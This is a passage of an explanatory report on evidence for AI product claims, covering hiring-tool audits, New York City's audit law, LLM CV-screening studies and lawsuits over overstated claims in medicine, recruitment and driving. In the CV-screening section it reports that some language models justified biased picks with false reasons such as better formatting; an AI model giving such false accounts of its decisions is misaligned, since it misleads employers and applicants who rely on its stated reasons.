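Crystal and Humantic AI sold software that inferred applicants' personalities from their CVs or LinkedIn profiles, so employers could rank candidates by how well they matched an ideal. Crystal advertised 80% accuracy and Humantic AI between 80% and 100%, but neither explained what it counted as accurate. Both scored people on DiSC, a four-trait personality scheme whose website advises against using it to screen job applicants.

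Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, tested whether the tools' scores were stable, not whether they were accurate. An accurate personality score must be stable; for example, it should not change because someone saved her CV in a different format. Between November 2020 and September 2021, the researchers paid about $3,000 for subscriptions and submitted material from 94 graduate students at New York University. They changed one thing at a time, as far as they could, and checked whether the tools still ranked the students in the same order.

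They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Following a standard from psychological testing, they treated 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as desirable. Each range below runs from the tool's least stable trait to its most stable.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
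| A LinkedIn link added to the CV | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile in place of the CV | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| Same CV scored a month later | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Both tools gave consistent scores when they scored an identical file twice, but Crystal's scores were less consistent when only the file format changed. When a PDF replaced plain text, two students' scores for "steadiness" rose from about 30 to about 60 out of 100, and two others' scores fell by about as much.

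Humantic AI had trouble with links because it permanently tied an email address to a LinkedIn link when a CV contained both. When the researchers then submitted a page containing only the email address, the software returned the same personality. Most of the CVs behind the third row mentioned LinkedIn, so the software was partly comparing LinkedIn profiles with themselves. For the 27 students whose CVs did not mention it, the correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.30, so the two rankings were at most weakly related.

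These figures limit how accurate the tools can have been. If Crystal's CV scores and LinkedIn scores each had a correlation of 0.9 with people's real traits, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.62. It was no higher than 0.53 for any of Crystal's four traits. This doesn't strictly refute the advertised 80% accuracy, because Crystal never defined it, but an employer who read that claim would not have expected the result to depend so much on which document it uploaded.

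The students were all in technical subjects at one university, and people who resemble each other are harder to rank consistently. That can't be the main explanation for the inconsistent rankings, since Humantic AI ranked the same students almost identically across file formats. The last row is weaker evidence, because people edit their LinkedIn profiles. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate, but Rhea and colleagues declined to stay independent. They saw no sign that the company changed its software in response, though they couldn't rule it out. The results describe the products as they were in 2020 and 2021.

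### Two audits with the vendor's cooperation

An outsider who buys a subscription sees only a tool's inputs and outputs. Pymetrics and HireVue each paid an auditor to look further, but one audit went much further than the other.

| | pymetrics | HireVue |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Researchers at Northeastern University, summer 2020 | The consultancy ORCAA, April and May 2020 |
| Product | Games for screening applicants | Ready-made video and game assessments for early-career applicants |
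| Material examined | Source code, internal documents and data | Documents, and interviews with staff and outsiders |
| Main question | Does the process enforce the four-fifths rule? | How could the assessment be unfair, and to whom? |
| Tested against job performance? | No | No |

In the pymetrics system, an employer's existing staff play 12 games, and a model learns to pick applicants who play like the best performers. Pymetrics then checks the model's pass rates on other players whose race and gender it knows. It said it retrained any model that broke the four-fifths rule and gave up if it could not find one that complied.

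Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, read the code and found that it did this for all seven racial and gender groups that US regulators define. They also fed the system corrupted data to try to get a biased model past the check, but every attempt failed. Pymetrics didn't know in advance which tests they would run, and it paid the university before seeing the findings. The contract let the researchers publish unfavorable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem.

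This is good evidence that the company did what it said it did, within limits both sides agreed beforehand. Wilson and colleagues accepted the four-fifths rule as the standard of fairness and did not test combinations of groups, such as Black men. They had to trust that pymetrics had given them representative code, although they later watched an employee build and deploy a model the same way. They could not vouch for models the company customised for particular clients. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), a published version by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, is less independent than the original report because four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics.

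Public accounts sometimes overstated the audit's scope. In the Wall Street Journal's *AI Could Cut Hiring Biases as Companies Make Push to Find Workers* (2022), chief executive Frida Polli is reported as saying that Northeastern's experts had audited the algorithms to ensure they don't inadvertently discriminate. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* was more accurate because it mentioned only unequal effects by race or gender, and the auditors had not examined discrimination by age or disability. Both articles paraphrase Polli, so the journalists may have chosen the words. Another criticism, in *Who audits the auditors*, is that the audit did not address whether the games picked out the best applicants. Wilson and colleagues had already said this, explaining that as computer scientists they were not qualified to judge it.

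HireVue's auditor, ORCAA, did much less technical work. Its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the process "an extended conversation" about what could go wrong, with groups including HireVue's staff, a client and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also found that the scores matched those candidates would have got from trained human reviewers or psychometric tests. That is useful to know, but reviewers and software can agree that a candidate seems dependable and both be wrong about how dependable the candidate will be at work.

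The process did find a real problem. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, and it did so more often for some ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers. After the audit, HireVue let the algorithm score short answers too, which closed the gap in who got a human reviewer. ORCAA did not report what happened to those candidates' scores, and it took HireVue's word for which promised fixes the company had made.

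### How HireVue described its audit

HireVue's (2021) press release announcing the result called the audited product "a representative use case", but ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". The audit also left out HireVue's custom assessments, which can predict outcomes such as sales or performance reviews.

Alex Engler wrote in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that HireVue had misrepresented the audit, which had not independently analysed the company's data or directly evaluated its models. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI for bias, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into "marketing collateral" and was undermining the whole field.

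HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, replied that the company had been open to any type of audit and had not limited the auditors' access. She said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case, that the press release had named it, and that it overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. Part of this defence is sound, since the release did say that the audit covered early-career hiring and quoted ORCAA's conclusion without cutting the words about fairness and bias. But the word "representative" contradicts the auditor on what a buyer would most need to know.

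According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, a buyer could have found the contradiction by reading the report, but only after signing a legal agreement. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case, and passing a hard test would be stronger evidence than passing an ordinary one. But Engler thought the audit had missed the kinds of model most likely to be biased. Without test results for the other models, outsiders can't tell whether the case was harder or easier than most.

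Critics also objected to the word "audit". In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier, who runs an organisation that trains AI auditors, dismissed the HireVue and pymetrics reports as "a consulting gig" because the field had no common standards. His criticism seems fair to the HireVue report but harsh on the pymetrics one, whose auditors tried to break the code and were free to publish whatever they found.

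### The end of facial analysis

The same press release announced that HireVue had dropped visual analysis, which could let a candidate's facial movements affect the score. HireVue had removed the feature from new assessments early in 2020, before ORCAA started its audit, although the timing of the announcement made the change look like a result of the audit. It was removing the feature from older models as each came up for annual review.

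HireVue said that language analysis had improved so much that visual data no longer added significantly to its predictions. The company had also been under pressure, because a year before the announcement the privacy group EPIC (2021) had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's claims to measure qualities such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence" were unproven. People ORCAA interviewed worried that facial analysis made candidates uncomfortable and would send those with head or face coverings to human review more often. HireVue later dropped the analysis of vocal tone too, and its chief executive told TechTarget that the feature no longer had predictive value.

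Neither decision proves that the features never worked. But HireVue's website offered no validation information in 2019, and ORCAA's report contains no measurement of what facial analysis contributed. The public therefore could not judge the feature while HireVue was selling it, and learned that it added little only when the company chose to say so.

### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to make outside checks routine with Local Law 144, which it enacted in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. *Frida Polli*, the Milken Institute's biography of the founder of Pymetrics, says the company played a "pivotal role" in getting the law passed. The law requires tests for bias, so an employer can comply without any evidence that its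 software finds good workers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules also let each auditor decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out data from particular periods if the choice is disclosed. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) studied audits done under the law while building software to automate them. They discuss problems including unreliable data and the range of groups covered.

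It can be unclear whether the law applies. In its *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), BABL AI tested a pymetrics model as though the law covered it but declined to say whether it did. It also made the company responsible for the accuracy of the documents it submitted. If an employer posts no audit, it may be breaking the law or may not use a tool the law covers, and an outsider usually can't tell which, a problem reflected in the title of Wright, Muenster and colleagues' 2024 study of the law, *Null Compliance*. The published audits are subject to a selection effect, since an employer with an embarrassing result has a reason to stop using the tool or argue that the law doesn't apply.

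In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the agency had found one. The 17 instances may not all be violations, because the Comptroller's staff faced the same doubt about which tools the law covers.

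The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a statement from the Comptroller's office that the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so they were unlikely to complain, and a system that waits for complaints will miss the least open employers. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve. The law has produced some public audits, but its first two years give little idea of how many employers' tools would pass one.

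### Language models that screen CVs

Much of this history concerns games, videos and personality scores, but an employer can now paste two CVs into a general-purpose language model and ask which candidate is better. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of CVs written so that one candidate is better, which avoids the need for data on how anyone performed at work.

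The researchers took 186 real job advertisements and had a language model write a CV that met every essential requirement of each one. They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three of those requirements, and stronger ones by adding the same number of desirable extras. Nine models had to choose the better candidate from each pair or decline to choose. The table shows seven of them, and each range covers two sets of CVs written by Claude and Gemini models.

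| Model | Right choice, one qualification apart | Right choice, three apart | Share of errors in which it chose the weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% to 93% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83% to 90% | 98% to 99% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% to 88% | 98% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% to 73% | 91% to 95% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% to 59% | 86% to 97% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% to 50% | 76% to 88% | 6% |
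| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% to 67% | 73% to 81% | 65% |

Llama 3.3 70B seems to do no better than chance when candidates are close, but the last column shows that nearly all its errors were refusals to choose. Averaged over all the pairs, it picked the weaker candidate about 2% of the time. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so about 18% of the time, although it had more right answers on close pairs. An employer who passes undecided cases to a recruiter would be better off with the 70B model. An employer who wants every applicant ranked automatically can't use refusals and would have to make the model choose.

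The larger and newer models did well, and the newest in the test date from 2025, so current ones may do better. However, the task was easier than real screening because one candidate always had everything the other had and more, whereas real applicants usually have different strengths. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised CVs that people had posted on Reddit, the share of right choices fell by an average of nine percentage points, and from 94% to 87% for GPT-5. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) concerns another weakness, that a CV's presentation can affect the result even when the candidate's competence stays the same. Crystal had a similar problem with PDFs.

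Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed only in signs of race or gender, such as a name or an award from a professional association. The right answer was to decline to choose. On software engineering jobs, GPT-5 declined 98% of the time and Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, only 37%. Some models justified their choice with false reasons, such as better formatting.

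When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose, several picked White men least often, the reverse of the bias earlier studies had found. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The researchers suggest that developers may have overcorrected for the old bias. The direction of the bias also varied by job, so an employer can't assume that a result for software engineers applies to nurses.

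However, forcing a model to choose can itself make the model look biased. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons by nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. The standard forced-choice test produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, meaning that one group's selection rate was 39% of another's. The format of the test and the position of the CVs caused this gap, not real bias. Castleman and colleagues put their CVs in random order, which guards against the effect of position but not necessarily against the effect of the format. An auditor who relied on the standard test could report that a model fell far short of the four-fifths rule even though it had no real preference between the groups.

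## What lawsuits, regulators and internal documents revealed

An outside test can show that a product falls short of a claim, but it seldom shows whether the company knew. For example, Rhea and colleagues found that Crystal's personality scores changed with the format of a CV, but they could not tell whether Crystal had checked for this. Courts and regulators can demand a company's test results, emails and slides, and leaks sometimes reveal the same material. These records can show what evidence a company had when it made a claim and what its staff had already reported.

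US advertising law requires companies to have evidence for a claim when they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Workado, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, and barred the company from making any claim about accuracy unless it has reliable evidence for that claim "at the time it is made". A company that guessed a figure would break that rule even if the figure later proved correct.

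Legal documents vary in how much they prove. A complaint gives one side's case, and the FTC can issue one with only "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. Many companies then settle without admitting anything. A jury's verdict or a ruling after a hearing is stronger evidence, though a higher court can overturn it, and an admission is stronger still. The table sorts six cases by how the developer's claim went wrong.

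| Case | Kind of overclaim | How firmly established |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies (hospital summaries) | Claim without evidence | Texas alleged it, the company denied it and they settled |
| Joonko (recruitment) | Claim without evidence | A regulator's allegations against the founder |
| Workado (detecting AI text) | Evidence from a different setting | The FTC alleged it and the company settled without admitting or denying it |
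| IBM Watson for Oncology (cancer treatment) | Evidence from a different setting, and omission of bad news | Leaked slides that no court has examined |
| Tesla (driver assistance) | Name that contradicts the manual | A state ruling after a hearing |
| Cruise (robotaxis) | Omission of bad news | The company admitted filing a false report |

### Claims without evidence

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. These are the same rate, so a buyer would need to know how "critical" differs from "severe". Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes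 a definition of hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading", which doesn't specify which incorrect statements are severe.

The company's own figures were hard to follow. In an August 2023 press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) put its severe hallucination rate at less than 0.1%, or one in 1,000. The limit it later advertised was 0.001%, which is 100 times lower. At the top of the release, it also wrote the rate as "<.001" with no percent sign, which equals 0.1% but which a hurried reader could take for 0.001%.

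A severe error rate below one in 100,000 is difficult to demonstrate. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, a check of 300,000 summaries would still find no severe errors about one time in 20, so Pieces would have needed to check roughly that many and find none to be confident of its claim. It had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, which was enough, but someone had to compare them with the patients' records. A hospital executive quoted in the 2023 release pointed to how few edits clinicians made, which is weaker evidence because doctors don't correct errors they miss. The company also credited human supervision for its low rate, so a hospital would want to know whether Pieces had counted errors before or after a person corrected the draft.

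In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced that an investigation had found the advertised rates "likely inaccurate". His office gave no corrected rate. Pieces settled without a fine and agreed either to explain in its advertising what its measures mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately. It also accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement, and said it was developing a way to classify hallucinations by risk because the industry had no such system.

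That last point is reasonable, but it weakens the claim. Without a shared definition of "severe", a hospital could not compare the rate with another vendor's or check it against its own records. The public file shows that a hospital could read a rate stated to a thousandth of a percent without learning what Pieces had counted. It does not establish whether Pieces had good evidence, poor evidence or none.

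Joonko, a recruitment start-up, said it used AI to help employers find candidates from under-represented groups. In June 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what US companies tell investors, accused its founder, Ilit Raz, of defrauding investors of at least $21 million. The SEC alleged that Raz claimed more than 100 customers, invented testimonials from some of them, and forged bank statements and contracts when an investor asked questions. Federal prosecutors in New York brought criminal charges at the same time.

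If the allegations are true, someone made up the support for Joonko's claims. The allegations mostly concern customers and revenue, so the case reveals little about how well the software matched people to jobs. Its lesson for buyers is that customer testimonials, which they often accept as evidence, are worth very little until someone calls the customers.

### Evidence from a different setting

Workado had a test result behind its advertised claim that its AI Content Detector could tell human writing from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy. For a time, it sold unlimited use for $49 a month. Most of its customers wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado took the underlying model from a public website, where students in Norway had posted it after building it for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it on summaries of academic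 papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text. In their tests on other kinds of writing, which were also public, the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written text. Workado ran no tests of its own, yet it told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia and could recognise text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. It settled the case in 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025).

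The FTC's publicity was slightly wrong to compare the detector to a coin toss. Its April 2025 announcement gave the detector's accuracy on general text as 53%, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53% is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written text it detected. If that figure and the 74.5% come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly passed about 96% of the human ones, whereas a coin toss would wrongly flag half of them. That difference would matter a great deal to a student accused of cheating. In its complaint, the FTC was more careful and limited the comparison to customers who want to know whether their AI-written copy will be detected. On either figure, Workado had no basis for advertising 98% accuracy to its customers.

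According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the order bans the old claim and requires Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a new one. A customer who had seen "tested on academic abstracts" beside the 98.3% figure could have spotted the problem without technical knowledge.

IBM's Watson for Oncology had a similar weakness, with more at stake. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, to recommend treatments for individual patients, and marketed it as a way to bring the hospital's expertise to doctors around the world. In July 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides from the summer of 2017. According to the slides, IBM engineers and the hospital's doctors had trained the system on a small number of invented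 patients for each cancer type, ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer.

Invented cases, like the written scenarios in the Oxford chatbot study, are simpler than those of real cancer patients, who have other illnesses, earlier treatments and gaps in their records. The training cases also reflected the preferences of a few specialists at one wealthy American hospital, and a doctor in another country might have good reason to disagree with those preferences.

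Some published studies of Watson looked favourable. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) reported that its recommendations agreed with those of specialists in Bengaluru, India, in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. This is evidence that the software usually proposed something the local doctors found acceptable. But agreement does not show that the software improves doctors' decisions, since a tool that always agreed with them would change no patient's treatment.

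### Omission of bad news

According to the same IBM slides, customers and medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and the system suggested a drug that carries a warning about severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a test case and that no real patient had received the advice. IBM replied that it had improved the product in response to feedback.

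STAT did not report that the system had harmed anyone, and testing is meant to find bad recommendations. IBM's fault, if the slides are accurate, was to keep selling the product to hospitals that had no access to these findings. The evidence is limited because the public saw only the parts of the slides that journalists quoted, and IBM never had to answer them in court. Still, an outside team could not have learned from studying agreement rates that IBM's own staff were already warning about the product.

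Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, withheld part of what happened in one crash. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

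Cruise's early public account described the first collision and the braking but left out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next morning. Staff had planned to play the full video at these meetings without commentary. In several meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees intended to mislead officials at the meetings.

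Cruise also left the dragging out of its crash report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. In November 2024, it admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

A developer can publish an accurate count of incidents and still hide the safety problems they reveal. Cruise had reported the crash, so leaving out the dragging did not change its crash rate. But the omission made the crash look like bad luck caused by another driver, and it hid from regulators a software fault that might recur whenever a person was under a car.

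### Names that contradict the manual

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of misleading advertising for its driver-assistance systems. Starting in May 2021, Tesla's website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The website also described the system as designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do this, and Tesla instructed drivers to stay attentive and ready to take over.

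An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and concluded that both names were misleading. The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or face suspension of its dealer licence.

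Tesla complied and kept both licences. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that by 17 February 2026 the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and that it had already renamed its other system Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after the DMV brought its case.

The ruling is firmer than the settlements with Pieces and Workado because a judge heard evidence from both sides. But the DMV decided only that the names promised a car that drives itself. It did not find that Tesla's systems are dangerous, so the ruling is compatible with crash records that suggest some benefit when a driver supervises. The misleading names could even do more harm as the systems improve, since a driver who rarely has to intervene has less reason to doubt that the car drives itself.

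On 25 April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for his phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. On 1 August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, calls this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

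The jury blamed McGee for about two-thirds of the harm and Tesla for the rest. Tesla's share was $42.6 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. According to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*, Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. The company argues that a carmaker should not pay for a reckless driver's negligence, and that McGee had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

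Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The case is pending before a federal appeals court, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that filed a brief in July asking the court to throw the verdict out. The Washington Legal Foundation asked the court to reverse the punitive damages, arguing in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment.

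The verdict is weaker evidence about Tesla's claims than the size of the award suggests. As Electrek points out, jurors saw internal Tesla evidence and heard how the company had marketed Autopilot, but they did not have to explain how much the marketing influenced their decision. They were also judging a 2019 car. The California ruling answers the question about the product names more directly, although it cost Tesla no money.

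### Mobley v. Workday

No court has decided whether the software in the best-known lawsuit over hiring tools did what the plaintiffs allege, so the case does not yet belong in any of the four groups. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs at employers that used its software and getting none of them. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours. Workday says its tools assess qualifications, not protected characteristics, and that its customers decide whom to reject.

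The judge, Rita Lin, has rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. In May 2025 she let people over 40 join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday called her decision a "preliminary, procedural ruling" resting on "allegations, not evidence", in a statement quoted by IBTimes UK's *Workday Hit With Lawsuit*. That description is accurate, since she let other applicants learn of the case and join it without deciding whether their claims were right.

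In June 2026, Lin ruled mostly for the plaintiffs. She rejected Workday's argument that California's employment law should not cover people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday develops and runs its screening from California. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, she also accepted that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. She dismissed a newly added claim about Asian American applicants. At this stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

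The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent much larger classes of applicants, and Workday filed its opposition on 10 November. It also asked Lin to break up the existing age group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in it. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged does not include it, and would not give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

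Workday defends its AI features with a comparison that reveals little about whether they disadvantage older people. The company says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This suggests that the AI had no part in many of the rejections, since fewer than one in five of those employers were using it. But most applications fail whether or not the employer uses the features. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Lists of rejections from both kinds of employer would therefore look much alike even if the features did disadvantage older people. A useful comparison would need the success rates of similar applicants, by age, with and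 without the features.

The plaintiffs' figures have the same limitation. At the average rate, someone who applied for 100 jobs would get seven or eight offers. Mobley's record is striking by comparison, but it could reflect filters that employers set up themselves or how well his experience matched the jobs. After almost four years of litigation, the public record contains no measurement of whether Workday's software treats older applicants worse.

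### Why these files cannot give a failure rate

Legal files and leaks show how claims go wrong but not how often, because they overrepresent false claims. Regulators rarely open cases against companies whose claims are true, and people have little reason to leak slides reporting that a product works as advertised. Epic's deterioration model, for example, scored almost exactly what the company said it would, and there is no legal file on it like Watson's.

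Many failures never appear in these files. A case is more likely to arise when someone has been hurt, when a claim contains a number that a regulator can check against a test, or when an employee is willing to talk. Researchers needed only hospital records, not a court, to find that Epic's first sepsis model fell short in every outside test that Patel and colleagues pooled. Vague claims are hard to disprove, and an applicant wrongly rejected by software may never learn that it was involved. Two of the six cases here involve omitted bad news, but that share is an unreliable guide to how common such omissions are, because successful ones never become public.

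Bringing more cases would not solve this, because regulators would still choose the ones that showed signs of trouble. To estimate how often claims fail, someone has to list the products before knowing how their claims turned out, then count both the claims that held up and those that failed.

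## How often and how far claims fall short

Medicine comes closest to having such a count, because regulators publish lists of authorised AI products that researchers can work through. The results are easy to misuse, because "base rate" can mean the share of claims that no outsider has tested, the share of tested claims that fail, or the size of the shortfall. Suppose outsiders have tested 20 of the 100 products on a market and found that ten fell slightly short of their claims. Vendors could correctly say that only 10% of products are known to fall short, and a critic could correctly say that half of those tested did. Both statements leave out that the shortfalls were small and that outsiders haven't tested the other 80 products.

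### Claims that no outsider has tested

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%), and 12 of those devices had trial results published in journals. Only three devices had a trial whose main measure was patients' health, such as survival or serious illness. Companies led 32 of the 34 trials.

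The true numbers are probably higher. The researchers found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages for each device, so they would tend to miss trials that a hospital or university began after the device went on sale. They also counted only trials, and a company can test software on stored images without registering one. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* used a looser standard and found some details of a study for 53% of 691 devices. Six of those studies were randomised trials.

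The European radiology survey is a better guide to how many products had any outside check. Antonissen and colleagues found no published paper for 34% of 173 products, so at least that share had no published independent test by March 2023. The real share is almost certainly higher, because vendors were involved in more than half of the newer papers. The survey doesn't report how many products had papers only from their vendors.

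A product with no published test may still have been tested privately. ASTP (2025), the US government's health-technology office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024 and that most hospitals evaluated at least some of their models, though fewer evaluated all or most of them. In a study from the University of Minnesota, 61% of hospitals had checked their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias, and better-funded hospitals were more likely to have made these checks. Hospitals seem to share few of these results. Epic supplies records software to about 41% of the US inpatient market, yet Patel and colleagues found only 22 usable studies of its tools from more than seven years.

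### Tested claims that fail

Six of Epic's tools have both a score stated by Epic and an outside test. In the outside tests, all six scored lower on average than Epic stated, two by only 0.01 and the other four by at least 0.03. One of those four, the readmission tool, showed no shortfall among ordinary US inpatients.

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 radiology algorithms and found that 81% did worse on outside data. That figure exaggerates the problem, because about half would do at least slightly worse by chance even if there were no real drop in performance. A better guide is the 49% whose performance fell by 0.05 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Yu and colleagues found no study features associated with larger drops, so a buyer could not have identified the weak algorithms from how their developers had tested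 them.

*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of papers from 2015 to 2019, found losses of a similar size. In the 77 studies that allowed a comparison, performance fell by an average of 6%, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The two reviews cover overlapping years and probably share some algorithms, so they do not fully confirm each other.

Eye screening has the best-designed count, because the researchers listed the products before testing any of them. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, invited 25 manufacturers to submit software for a test on 1.2 million images from an NHS screening programme in London. Eight agreed, and all of their systems caught at least 95% of the most serious disease, which was about as much as the programme's human graders caught, or more.

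The failure rate depends on what counts as a pass. None of the eight systems failed on serious disease. The NHS also expects its human graders to catch more than 85% of all cases that need a referral, and two of the eight systems caught fewer. It expects graders to clear more than 80% of the people who don't need a referral, and only Remidio's system met both standards, so seven of the eight failed. Requiring both is too harsh for the planned use, in which the software would only decide which images a person looks at, so a false alarm would take up some of a grader's time instead of leading to a hospital visit. None of these failure rates is based on a comparison with the makers' own figures.

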